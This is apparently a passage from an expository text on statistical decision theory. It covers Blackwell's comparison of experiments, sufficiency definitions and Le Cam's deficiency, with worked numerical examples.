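If $Q$ is a garbling of $P$, condition 4 also holds. Suppose $z$ came from applying $K$ to an outcome of $P$. Under the given prior, the probability that this outcome was $x$ is $P(x)K(z \mid x)/Q(z)$. As Börgers shows, the posterior after $z$ is the average of the posteriors after each $x$, weighted by these probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values. Averaging over all $z$ gives condition 4.

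Condition 4 implies condition 3. The expected loss of the best action, $r(q)$, is a concave function of the posterior $q$, so $-r$ is convex. By condition 4, the expected value of $-r$ is at least as high with $P$, so the Bayes risk is no higher with $P$. This holds for every loss under the given prior, and the proof that a garbling exists needed only one prior.

Economists call the relation in condition 4 a *mean-preserving spread*. Both sets of posteriors average to the prior, but those after the better experiment lie further from it. For two states, the posterior is a single number $p$, and Blackwell showed that it is enough to test the convex functions $\max(p-t,\,0)$ for every threshold $t$. Any convex function of $p$ can be built from these plus a straight line, which doesn't affect the comparison because the averages are equal. Each function corresponds to a choice of whether to act,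 where acting is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds $t$. Two signals about a two-valued state can therefore be compared using only yes-or-no decisions, at every ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error.

Suppose acting when $Y=0$ incurs a loss of $k \ge 1$, and failing to act when $Y=1$ incurs a loss of 1. The Bayes risk with $B$ is 0.425 for all such $k$. With $A$ it is $(k+1)/8$ up to $k=3$ and 0.5 for larger $k$. The two risks are equal at $k=2.4$, with $A$ better for smaller $k$ and $B$ better for larger $k$.

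For signals with only two outcomes, the test is simpler still. One signal dominates another when its two posteriors lie on or outside the other's. Blackwell applied this to a sampling problem in which 10 per cent of a population carry a gene and 30 per cent have a disease. Either the two are unrelated and 3 per cent of people have both, or they are related and 6 per cent have both. A researcher can draw a person at random from one of four groups (people with the gene, without the gene, with the disease or without the disease) and test for the other characteristic. The results below assume equal priors.

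| Group sampled | Positive if unrelated | Positive if related | Posterior of "unrelated" after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.636 |
| People with the disease | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.529 |
| Non-carriers | 0.30 | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.488 |
| People without the disease | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.636 | 0.488 |

The posteriors from sampling carriers are 0.333 and 0.636, and all the others lie between them, so sampling carriers is best whatever the researcher then has to decide. Someone who has tested a carrier can reproduce the second row by keeping a positive result one time in three and otherwise recording a negative. This garbling turns 0.30 and 0.60 into 0.10 and 0.20. Sampling people with the disease and sampling people without it are not comparable in this example, because neither pair of posteriors lies within the range of the other. Blackwell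 proved that sampling the rarest of the four groups is always best, for samples of any size.

With three states, a very good signal can fail to dominate a nearly worthless one. In an example based on Blackwell's, a first coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, and a second coin does so with probability 0.49, 0.50 or 0.52. The second coin is not a garbling of the first. Randomly relabeling the first coin's results always leaves the probability of heads in state 2 halfway between those in states 1 and 3, and 0.50 is not halfway between 0.49 and 0.52.

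The theorem guarantees that some decision favours the second coin. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and a bet wins 0.5 in states 1 and 3 and loses 1 in state 2. The first coin doesn't help, because state 2 has posterior probability 1/3 after either result and the bet breaks even. After heads on the second coin, the probability of state 2 falls to $0.50/1.51 \approx 0.331$, and the bet is slightly favourable. Betting only after heads gains about 0.0017 on average. The Blackwell order treats this tiny advantage the same as a large one, whereas Le Cam's 1964 measure of approximate sufficiency distinguishes between them.

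### What the theorem says about a representation

Since a representation $T$ of $X$ is always a garbling of $X$, the theorem implies that $T$ is as useful as $X$ in every decision problem exactly when $X$ is also a garbling of $T$, meaning that some rule can regenerate the distribution of $X$ from $T$ without using the state.

With finitely many states, it also means that the posterior given $X$ is a function of $T$. To prove this, consider one particular decision problem, which is to report a probability $a_y$ for each state $y$. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the actual state and 0 for every other. The best report is the posterior. Let $p_y(X)$ be the posterior probability of state $y$ given $X$, and let $\bar p_y(T)$ be its posterior probability given $T$, which is the average of $p_y(X)$ over the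 observations that lead to that value of $T$. Subtracting the two Bayes risks gives

$$R_T - R_X = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \big(p_y(X) - \bar p_y(T)\big)^2\Big].$$

If $T$ loses nothing in any problem, it loses nothing in this one, so the right-hand side is zero. Every observation with positive probability then has the same posterior as its value of $T$, so $T$ never merges observations with different posteriors. Conversely, if the posterior is a function of $T$, $T$ is sufficient in the classical sense, as the previous section showed, and therefore loses nothing in any problem.

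In the four-outcome example, replacing $X$ with the two-valued $T$ shifts every posterior by 0.15. The squared shift is 0.0225 for each of the two states, so the Bayes risk for reporting probabilities rises by $R_T - R_X = 0.045$, from 0.33 with $X$ to 0.375 with $T$. For guessing $Y$, $T$ is just as good as $X$.

This argument does not need a separating hyperplane, because $T$ is derived from $X$ and its posteriors are averages of those of $X$. The harder half of Blackwell's theorem matters for signals without such a connection, such as $A$ and $B$, or for two different representations of the same data. Neither representation has to dominate the other, even if one is much smaller.

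### Mutual information does not decide the comparison

The Blackwell order is only a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of signals unranked, whereas a single number can rank all signals. Building on Shannon's work, Lindley (1956) proposed such a measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He used the mutual information between the signal and the state, which depends on a prior over the states.

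This measure never contradicts the Blackwell order. Shannon's entropy is a concave function of the posterior, so its negative is one of the convex functions in condition 4. An experiment that dominates another therefore has at least as much mutual information under every prior. Stone (1961), in *Non-Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments and Their Use for Experiments Involving Location Parameters*, credits this result to Lindley and shows that the two comparisons are not equivalent.

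The signals $A$ and $B$ show that the converse fails. With equal priors, $A$ removes $\ln 2 + 0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25 \approx 0.131$ nats of uncertainty (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). $B$ removes all $\ln 2$ nats with probability 0.15 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.104 nats.

| | No signal | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.131 | 0.104 |
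| Bayes risk, zero-one loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Bayes risk, 4-to-1 loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.425 |

Someone who chose the signal with more mutual information would take $A$ for both problems. Under the 4-to-1 loss, $A$ is worthless because a posterior of 0.75 is never high enough to justify acting, while $B$ is useful because it occasionally provides certainty. Lindley intended his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. However, if a representation $T$ of $X$ has as much mutual information with the state as $X$ does, then $T$ loses no decision value. This is because entropy is strictly concave, so merging observations with different posteriors always loses some information. Choosing by mutual information can go wrong only when both signals are imperfect, as when someone must choose between two lossy summaries.

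### Repeated observations

Blackwell proved in 1951 that if one experiment dominates another, then any number of independent repetitions of the first dominate the same number of repetitions of the second. He also asked whether the reverse holds, that is, whether one experiment must dominate another if two independent copies of the first dominate two independent copies of the second.

The answer is no. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (2019), credit the first example to a 1951 paper by Stein, which they could not obtain. Torgersen gave a later example in *Comparison of Experiments When the Parameter Space Is Finite* (1970), as did Azrieli in *Comment on "The Law of Large Demand for Information"* (2014).

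Mu and colleagues give an example using Azrieli's family of signals. Signal $C$ is blank half the time, and when it is not blank, it matches the true state with probability 0.8. Signal $D$ is never blank and matches the true state with probability 0.695. With equal priors and zero-one loss, the error probabilities are as follows.

| Independent readings | With $C$ | With $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3500 | 0.3050 |
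| 2 | 0.2750 | 0.3050 |
| 3 | 0.2255 | 0.2223 |

With a single reading, $D$ is better for guessing the state, but $C$ is better when the loss from acting wrongly is three times the loss from failing to act (Bayes risk 0.45 for $C$ and 0.5 for $D$), so the two are not comparable. A second reading of $D$ does not improve the guess, because two readings that agree leave it unchanged and two that disagree cancel out. With $C$, a second reading helps because it may fill in a blank left by the first. Two readings of $C$ are at least as good as two of $D$ at every ratio of the two losses, though sometimes only slightly better. Under the 4-to-1 loss, the Bayes risks are 0.440 for $C$ and 0.445 for $D$. With three readings, $D$ is again slightly better for guessing, because a majority can settle disagreements.

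Mu and colleagues also found out when one signal dominates another for all sufficiently large samples. Their condition uses the *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. For a signal about a two-valued state, the divergence of order $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{t-1}\,\log \sum_x P(x \mid y)^{t}\,P(x \mid y')^{1-t},$$

where $y$ is one state and $y'$ is the other. At $t=1$ the formula is undefined, and one uses its limit, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For $n$ independent readings, every one of these divergences is $n$ times as large, so a comparison of divergences comes out the same at any sample size. Each of them is also tied to the value of the signal in one particular decision problem. A signal can therefore dominate in large samples only if its divergences are at least as high at every order, whichever state comes first.

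Mu and colleagues proved the converse for two states. If all the divergences of one signal are strictly higher than those of the other, it dominates from some sample size onwards, except possibly when the two signals' most extreme likelihood ratios coincide. For signals in Azrieli's family, comparing the divergences at order one half is enough, as he had conjectured. The divergence at that order is 0.211 for $C$ and 0.165 for $D$, so $C$ dominates in all large enough samples, even though it does not with three readings.

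The theorem also applies to the comparison of $A$ and $B$ in large samples, since it allows the better signal to reveal the state with certainty as long as the other does not. For every order between 0 and 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.85 for $B$ and at least 0.866 for $A$. A smaller sum means a higher divergence at these orders, so $B$ has the higher divergence. From order 1 upwards, $B$'s divergences are infinite. Given enough independent readings, $B$ is therefore at least as good as $A$ in every decision problem, although a single reading of $A$ contains more mutual information and is much better for guessing. With 200 readings, the probability of a wrong guess is about $4 \times 10^{-15}$ with $B$ and $18 \times 10^{-15}$ with $A$.

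A similar reversal can happen with a single reading if the decision-maker has another source of information. Adding the same independent source to two signals preserves any ranking they already have, but Mu and colleagues showed that it can also make two incomparable signals comparable. Outside the same exceptional cases, and for signals that never reveal the state with certainty, such a source exists exactly when one signal has higher Rényi divergences than the other at every order.

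## How far the definitions of sufficiency agree, 1954–1982

By the mid-1950s, statisticians had a third definition of sufficiency besides the classical and Bayesian ones. A statistic $T$ is sufficient in this decision-based sense if, for every decision problem and every rule based on the data, some rule based on $T$ alone does as well in every state. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, follows Lucien Le Cam in presenting the three definitions together. She also quotes Halmos and Savage's remark that prominent statisticians disagreed about "just what a sufficient statistic is sufficient to do".

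The previous sections showed that the definitions agree when there are finitely many states and observations. They also agree in every dominated model, which covers most models in everyday use, such as normal distributions with an unknown mean. For any two states, if $T$ meets the Bayesian definition, it does so for priors that put all their weight on those two, so $T$ is classically sufficient for the pair. If $T$ meets the decision-based definition, it loses nothing in any decision problem about the pair, so by Blackwell's theorem it is again classically sufficient for them. Under either definition, $T$ is therefore *pairwise sufficient*, meaning sufficient for every pair of states taken alone. Ramamoorthi (1982) notes in *Sufficiency and pairwise sufficiency in standard Borel spaces. II* that pairwise sufficiency implies classical sufficiency in a dominated model. With finitely many states,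 this is because each likelihood ratio compares only two states, and the likelihood ratios together are sufficient.

### Replacing a rule based on the data

Halmos and Savage had only sketched the argument that a sufficient statistic is enough for making decisions. The statistician R. R. Bahadur gave a rigorous proof under quite general conditions in *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (1954). For any rule based on the data, there is a rule based on a sufficient statistic $T$ that takes each action with the same probability as the original rule in every state.

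It isn't necessary to generate artificial data to use such a rule. If the original rule takes action $a$ with probability $\delta(a \mid x)$ after observing $x$, the new rule averages these probabilities over the data that $T$ leaves open:

$$\gamma(a \mid t) = \sum_x P(x \mid T=t)\,\delta(a \mid x).$$

Because $T$ is sufficient, $P(x \mid T=t)$ does not depend on the state, so anyone can calculate $\gamma$ in advance. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.8, and someone declares it biased if the first two of four tosses are heads. A person who knows only the number of heads can instead declare the coin biased with the following probabilities.

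| Heads in four tosses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of declaring the coin biased | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Under both rules, the probability of declaring the coin biased is 0.25 if it is fair and 0.64 if it is biased. The expected losses are therefore the same, whatever the loss function.

Bahadur also extended the argument to sequential experiments, in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to take another. Someone tossing the coin in this way needs to remember only the number of tosses and the number of heads so far, both to decide when to stop and to make the final decision.

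### One decision problem can be enough

The decision-based definition covers infinitely many decision problems, but a single well-chosen problem can establish sufficiency. A class of rules is *essentially complete* if, for every rule, the class contains one whose expected loss is no higher in any state. In *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, Bahadur (1955) proved that in a decision problem with certain structural features, the rules based on $T$ are essentially complete if and only if $T$ is sufficient. Many estimation problems have these features.

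The problem of reporting probabilities from the previous section shows what kind of structure is needed. When the state $Y$ is 0 or 1, one can report a single probability $a$ that $Y=1$, with loss $(Y-a)^2$. This is the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts. If the posterior probability is $p$, the expected loss of reporting $a$ is

$$p(1-a)^2 + (1-p)a^2 = p(1-p) + (a-p)^2.$$

Any report other than $p$ therefore costs an extra $(a-p)^2$. With $p(X)$ for the posterior given $X$ and $\bar p(T)$ for the posterior given $T$, the earlier formula for the excess risk becomes

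$$R_T - R_X = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(X)-\bar p(T))^2\big].$$

The excess risk of using $T$ is the expected squared distance between the two posteriors. If this is zero for one prior that gives both states positive probability, then $T$ is classically sufficient, as shown earlier. Using $T$ therefore adds no risk under any other loss or prior.

In the four-outcome example, the Bayes risk rises from 0.165 with $X$ to 0.1875 with the two-valued $T$. This increase of 0.0225 is half the earlier figure, which was the sum of the squared errors for both states.

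The proof uses the squared distance for convenience, but it works whenever the lowest expected loss $r$ is *strictly* concave, because merging two observations with different posteriors then always increases the expected loss. Mussmann (1988), in *Sufficiency and Jensen's Inequality for Conditional Expectations*, uses this idea for any finite family of distributions. He shows that the same method proves an earlier characterization of sufficiency by Imre Csiszár. That characterization is based on the *f-divergences*, which measure how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of their likelihood ratio.

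Estimation problems can pass this test even when their best answer doesn't determine the whole posterior. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3, the task is to estimate it under squared error, and $X$ records only whether the state is 2. With equal priors, the best estimate is 2 whatever $X$ shows, because 1 and 3 are equally likely if the state is not 2. The Bayes risk is 2/3 with or without $X$, so comparing risks under this prior doesn't show any loss from discarding $X$.

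Essential completeness, however, requires a match in every state. With $X$, one can estimate 2 when $X$ shows that the state is 2, and 3 otherwise. This rule has no loss in states 2 and 3. No rule that ignores $X$ can achieve that, so those rules are not essentially complete. With finitely many states, each labelled with a different number, essential completeness of the rules based on $T$ under squared-error loss always implies that $T$ is sufficient. Essential completeness means that $T$ matches the Bayes risk of $X$ under every prior, including those on only two states. For two states, the best estimate determines the posterior, so $T$ is pairwise sufficient and therefore sufficient.

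How finely the loss functions distinguish between posteriors matters more than how many there are. Suppose the only decisions are whether to act, and the loss from acting wrongly is between two-thirds and three-halves of the loss from wrongly failing to act. There are infinitely many such loss functions, but their thresholds all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In the four-outcome example, $T$ is as good as $X$ for all of them, although $T$ is not sufficient.

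By contrast, a single loss with four actions is enough to show that $T$ loses decision value. If a forecaster scored by squared error may report only 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, each observation has a different best report. The risk is still 0.165 with $X$, but it rises to 0.21 with $T$.

### Where the definitions separate

The definitions can disagree when the model is not dominated. The following table assumes a *standard Borel* setting, where the data and the state are numbers, sequences of numbers, or objects that behave like them.

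| Implication | Finite or dominated model | Undominated model |
|---|---|---|
| Classical implies decision-based | Holds | Holds |
| Classical implies Bayesian | Holds | Holds |
| Decision-based implies Bayesian | Holds | Holds |
| Decision-based implies classical | Holds | Can fail |
| Bayesian implies classical | Holds | Can fail |
| Bayesian implies decision-based | Holds | Can fail |

The third implication follows from the squared-distance identity. If $T$ loses nothing when the task is to report the probability that the state lies in a given set, then $T$ must give that set the same posterior probability as the data do. If this holds for every set, $T$ and the data give the same posterior over the states.

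The argument through pairs of states fails in undominated models. In an example by Ramamoorthi, the data are a point in the unit square. In one state, the point is uniformly distributed on the diagonal. For each vertical line, there is another state in which the point is uniformly distributed on that line. The horizontal coordinate $T$ is pairwise sufficient because it distinguishes any two states with certainty. For instance, a point drawn from the diagonal has probability zero of having the same horizontal coordinate as a given vertical line.

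But $T$ fails all three definitions of sufficiency, even though it is sufficient for every pair of states. Suppose the diagonal has prior probability one half and the rest is spread evenly over the vertical lines. Observing the horizontal coordinate leaves the probability of the diagonal at one half. Observing the whole point almost certainly reveals whether the diagonal is the true state, because a point drawn from a vertical line almost never lies on the diagonal.

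### A finer statistic that is not sufficient

Under the classical definition, adding information to a sufficient statistic can make it insufficient in undominated models. Burkholder continued his 1961 work in *On the Order Structure of the Set of Sufficient Subfields*, where he gave an example of two statistics that are each sufficient but not jointly sufficient.

A simpler example shows how extra information can cause trouble. Suppose the data are a single number $x$, and the model contains every distribution symmetric about zero. The absolute value $|x|$ is sufficient, because a fair coin toss can restore the sign. A finer statistic also records the sign, except when $|x|$ is in some set $C$. To regenerate $x$ from this statistic, one would toss a coin for the sign if $|x|$ is in $C$, and otherwise use the recorded sign.

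Probability theory allows this rule only if $C$ is a *Borel set*, one that can be built from intervals in countably many steps. Suppose $C$ is not a Borel set, and the finer statistic consists of the answers to all Borel yes-or-no questions about $x$ whose answers do not depend on the sign when $|x|$ is in $C$. For each positive number, the model includes the distribution that puts probability one half on that number and one half on its negative. To work for all these distributions, a rule must give each sign probability one half exactly when $|x|$ is in $C$. The values of $|x|$ for which an allowed rule does this form a Borel set, so no allowed rule can work, and the finer statistic is not classically sufficient.

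This statistic still meets the other two definitions, because anyone who has it can ignore the sign and use $|x|$, which is enough for every posterior and every decision. *On a Theorem of Morimoto Concerning Sufficiency for Discrete Distributions* (1975) proves a result in the other direction for discrete distributions. If a statistic can match every test based on the data, where a test is a possibly randomized choice between two actions, then some statistic at least as coarse is classically sufficient, even if the original statistic is not.

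### A statistic that is enough only for Bayesians

The gap between the Bayesian and classical definitions can also affect decisions. In *A Bayes but Not Classically Sufficient Statistic*, Blackwell and Ramamoorthi (1982) constructed a testing problem in which a Bayesian can reduce the probability of error to zero, but no single rule can do so in every state. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (2020) gives a version that uses infinite sequences of the letters $a$ and $b$.

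In the example, each state is a distribution over such sequences. In an "$a$-state", the probability that the $n$th letter is $a$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and a "$b$-state" is defined the same way for $b$. The model contains every distribution of either type. The data consist of the sequence and one further letter $s$, which is always $a$ in an $a$-state and $b$ in a $b$-state. $T$ is the sequence without $s$.

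A Bayesian can recover $s$ from the sequence. Call a letter wrong if it does not match the type of the state. Under any given prior, the average probability that the $n$th letter is wrong approaches zero as $n$ grows. The Bayesian can therefore choose increasingly distant positions at which this probability is at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These bounds have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, only finitely many of the chosen letters are wrong, and all later ones match the type. Since the sequence already determines $s$, seeing $s$ does not change the posterior, so $T$ is Bayes sufficient.

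The positions have to depend on the prior, because the letters can settle at any speed. If the $n$th letter is wrong with probability $1/n$, independently of the others, infinitely many letters in the whole sequence are wrong. But at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of wrong letters is only one. In a state where the letters settle more slowly, these positions might not be far enough apart.

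No single rule works for every state. The proof uses a theorem about Borel sets, known as the Baire property. For any deterministic rule that probability theory allows, there is an opening string, a target sequence and a division of the later positions into consecutive blocks, such that the rule gives one fixed answer whenever a sequence starts with the string and matches the target on infinitely many blocks. Suppose this answer is $a$. We can then construct a $b$-state that always fools the rule:

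1. Start with the opening string, and arrange the later blocks into groups of one, two, three and so on.
2. In each group, pick one block at random and copy the target there.
3. Fill the other blocks with $b$.

A position in the $m$th group has probability $1/m$ of being in the copied block, so the probability of $b$ approaches 1, as a $b$-state requires. But every group contains a match with the target, so the rule always answers $a$ and is always wrong. If the fixed answer is $b$, the same construction with the letters exchanged gives an $a$-state on which the rule is wrong. Even if the rule randomizes, some state makes its error probability at least one half. Someone who sees $s$ is never wrong, so $T$ fails both the classical and the decision-based definitions.

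### Finite agents

Neither failure can arise for an agent that can receive only finitely many different observations, such as a computer with a fixed limit on the size of its input. Counting measure always dominates the agent's model, even if there are infinitely many states, so the three definitions agree. The finer statistic based on $C$ can't arise either, because a finite memory holds the answers to only finitely many yes-or-no questions, and adding such answers to a sufficient statistic leaves it sufficient.

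These equivalences concern exact equality, which is a practical difficulty for finite agents. With finitely many states, if $T$ has exactly the same Brier risk as $X$ under one prior that gives every state positive probability, $T$ loses nothing in any state. If the risks are only nearly equal, $T$ can still lose a great deal in an unlikely state. Suppose $X$ reveals $Y$, $T$ reveals nothing, and $Y=1$ has prior probability 0.001. Someone with $X$ has no loss, while someone with $T$ always reports 0.001 and loses only about 0.001 on average but about 0.998 when $Y=1$.

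## Le Cam's measure of approximate sufficiency, from 1964

A statistic that is sufficient under one model usually stops being sufficient when the model changes slightly. Suppose someone tosses a coin four times, and the first toss lands heads with probability $\theta + 0.001$ instead of $\theta$. One head followed by three tails is then slightly more likely than three tails followed by one head. The ratio of their probabilities is 1.0040 if $\theta = 0.5$ and 1.0063 if $\theta = 0.8$. Because this ratio depends on $\theta$, the number of heads is no longer sufficient. Blackwell's theorem then guarantees that the full sequence allows better decisions than the number of heads in some decision problem, but it doesn't show how small the advantage is.

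The exact theory also leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. The statistician Lucien Le Cam addressed both problems by measuring how badly one experiment simulates another. According to *Le Cam's comparison of experiments* (Delatte, 2022), Le Cam worked on this from the 1950s, building on Blackwell, Sherman, Stein and others, and published it in 1964 in the article *Sufficiency and Approximate Sufficiency*.

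### Deficiency and its direction

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For finitely many outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The *deficiency* of an experiment $P$ relative to an experiment $Q$ is the smallest worst-case total variation error with which $P$ can simulate $Q$:

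$$\delta(P,Q) = \min_K \max_y \; \tfrac12 \sum_z \Big| \sum_x K(z \mid x)\,P(x \mid y) - Q(z \mid y) \Big|.$$

As in the definition of a garbling, $K$ is a random rule that does not depend on the state. The deficiency is zero exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$, and it never exceeds 1.

Deficiency depends on the order of the two experiments. For a representation $T$ of $X$, $\delta(X,T)$ is always zero, because anyone with $X$ can compute $T$. *Approximate Computation via Decision-Theoretic Simulability* (Akdemir, 2025) points out that this zero does not show how much information $T$ keeps. The relevant quantity is $\delta(T,X)$, the error in regenerating the data from the representation. The *Le Cam distance* between two experiments is the larger of the two deficiencies, so for a representation and its data it is $\delta(T,X)$.

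Deficiency is also useful for comparing experiments when neither dominates the other. In the section on Blackwell's theorem, signal $A$ names the true state with probability 0.75, and signal $B$ reveals it with probability 0.15 and is otherwise blank. The best rule for simulating $B$ with $A$, judged by worst-case error, repeats the state $A$ names with probability 0.15 and otherwise reports a blank. Its error is 0.0375, the probability that it names the wrong state, which $B$ never does. The best rule for simulating $A$ with $B$ tosses a fair coin whenever $B$ is blank. It is correct with probability 0.575 instead of 0.75, an error of 0.175. $A$ therefore comes much closer to replacing $B$ than $B$ does to replacing $A$.

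The same section described a coin that was very informative about three states but did not dominate a nearly worthless one. The deficiency of the good coin relative to the poor one is 0.0025, and that of the poor coin relative to the good one is about 0.485.

For the cold coin, one can still shuffle the recorded heads and tails, which would reproduce the data's distribution exactly if all four tosses were alike. The change in the first toss shifts the distributions of the shuffled and true sequences by at most 0.001 each in total variation. The number of heads therefore has a deficiency of at most 0.002 relative to the full sequence.

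Published deficiencies can differ by a factor of two because some authors leave out the one half in the formula, so their values run from 0 to 2. Helgeland (1979), in *Additional Observations and Statistical Information in the Case of 1-Parameter Exponential Distributions*, uses this convention and measures a loss by its largest absolute value, so a loss that varies between −1 and 1 has size 1 but range 2. Delatte notes that Le Cam's 1986 book doubles the distance between distributions but halves it again when defining the deficiency. All values here use the formula above, which is scaled for losses between 0 and 1.

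### The randomization criterion

By Le Cam's *randomization criterion*, the deficiency $\delta(P,Q)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ if and only if, for every loss between 0 and 1 and every decision rule based on $Q$, some rule based on $P$ has an expected loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher in every state. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is Blackwell's theorem.

One direction follows from simulation, as in Blackwell's theorem. Suppose $K$ simulates $Q$ from $P$ with total variation error at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, and someone applies a decision rule intended for $Q$ to the simulated outcome $z$. Let $f_y(z)$ be the decision rule's expected loss after $z$ in state $y$, and let $\tilde Q(z \mid y)$ be the probability of drawing $z$. The excess loss is

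$$\sum_z \big(\tilde Q(z \mid y) - Q(z \mid y)\big)\, f_y(z).$$

Since $f_y$ lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when $f_y$ is 1 wherever the simulation makes an outcome too likely and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance, which is at most $\varepsilon$. The same bound holds after averaging over the states, so the Bayes risk with $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than with $Q$ under any prior.

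For the converse, suppose the Bayes risk with $P$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ higher, whatever the prior and the loss between 0 and 1. As in Börgers's proof of Blackwell's theorem, a zero-sum game yields a single rule $K$ that works for every problem. Let the available actions be the outcomes $z$ of $Q$. One player chooses a prior $\pi$ and a loss $L$, the other chooses $K$, and the second player pays the first

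$$\sum_y \pi(y) \sum_z L(y,z)\,\big(\tilde Q(z \mid y) - Q(z \mid y)\big).$$

This is the extra loss from using the simulated outcome instead of the real one as the action.

If the first player sees $K$ before moving, they do best by putting all the prior weight on the state that $K$ simulates worst and assigning a loss of 1 to each outcome that $K$ makes too likely there. The payment is then the worst-case total variation error of $K$, and the smallest value the second player can achieve is $\delta(P,Q)$. If the second player instead sees $\pi$ and $L$ before moving, they can choose the best rule for that one problem, and by assumption the payment is at most $\varepsilon$.

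The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't change the value of the game. It applies because the payment is linear in $K$ and linear in the products $\pi(y)L(y,z)$, and both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded. Therefore $\delta(P,Q) \le \varepsilon$. The proof also shows that the deficiency equals the largest increase in Bayes risk from using $P$ instead of $Q$, over all priors and all losses between 0 and 1.

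### The four-outcome example

In the four-outcome example, $T=0$ covers $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $T=1$ covers $x_3$ and $x_4$. A simple way to regenerate $X$ from $T$ is to pick one of the two covered outcomes with equal probability. This has an error of 0.15. For instance, when $Y=0$, it produces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with probability 0.375 each, while the true probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30.

A better rule sometimes draws an outcome that contradicts $T$.

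| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of drawing it after $T=0$ | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Probability of drawing it after $T=1$ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Simulated probability when $Y=0$ | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| True probability when $Y=0$ | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The simulation produces $x_2$ and $x_3$ with the correct probabilities. Its probability for $x_1$ is 0.075 too low and its probability for $x_4$ is 0.075 too high, so the total variation error is 0.075. By symmetry, the error is the same when $Y=1$, so $\delta(T,X) \le 0.075$.

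To show that no rule does better, we need only one decision problem in which someone with $T$ earns that much less on average than someone with $X$. Suppose a person can bet on the state for a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or abstain for a certain payoff of 0.75. With equal priors, someone with $X$ bets after $x_1$ or $x_4$, where they are right with probability 0.9, and abstains otherwise. They earn $\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.75) = 0.825$ on average. Someone with $T$ is right with probability 0.75 if they bet, so they earn 0.75 on average whether they bet or abstain. The difference is 0.075, so $\delta(T,X)$ is exactly 0.075.

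For larger finite tables, linear programming can find the deficiency, as Akdemir describes. The unknowns are the entries of $K$ and the error at each outcome in each state, and the program minimizes the largest total error. But the tables can be exponentially large. The table for a black-and-white image with 100 pixels would need $2^{100}$ columns.

### The value of one more observation

Deficiency can also show when collecting more data is not worthwhile. Suppose each observation is normally distributed with unknown mean and known variance. Helgeland reports a result by Torgersen that, in the convention used here, gives a deficiency of about $0.242/n$ for $n$ observations relative to $n+1$. After 100 observations, another one therefore lowers the Bayes risk by at most about 0.0024 in any problem with losses between 0 and 1. If each observation adds 0.001 to the loss, taking another is not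 worthwhile after about 242, whichever of these problems the data are used for.

This does not hold for every model. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, showed that the deficiency can stay above some positive constant however many observations one already has. Helgeland describes an example in which state $k$ divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^k$ equal strips, and the data are uniformly distributed over every second strip. Any finite number of observations leaves infinitely many states possible. In some of these states, someone who tries to invent the next observation will place it in an empty strip about half the time.

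Statisticians also use the Le Cam distance to replace a complicated model with a simpler one, such as a normal model in large samples. The benefit, according to *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory* (2011), is that solutions to certain decision problems transfer automatically between close models.

### Limits of the guarantee

The deficiency is a worst case over decision problems, so it can greatly overstate the added expected loss in a particular one. The guarantee also scales with the range of the loss function, the difference between its highest and lowest values.

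| Decision problem with equal priors | Range of the loss | Guaranteed limit | Actual increase in Bayes risk with $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess $Y$ | 1 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Report a probability, scored by squared error | 1 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Act or not, 4-to-1 loss | 4 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| Bet or abstain | 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

A deficiency of 0.001 allows an extra expected loss of up to 1,000 if the largest possible loss is 1,000,000. If the loss has no upper limit, a positive deficiency puts no limit on the extra expected loss.

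Deficiency is measured at the worst state, so its guarantee holds even in rare states. In the previous section's example of a one-in-a-thousand state, where $X$ reveals $Y$ and $T$ reveals nothing, the Brier risks were nearly equal, but $\delta(T,X)$ is 0.5. Averaging the error over the prior instead would give 0.001, because always reporting $Y=0$ is wrong only in the rare state.

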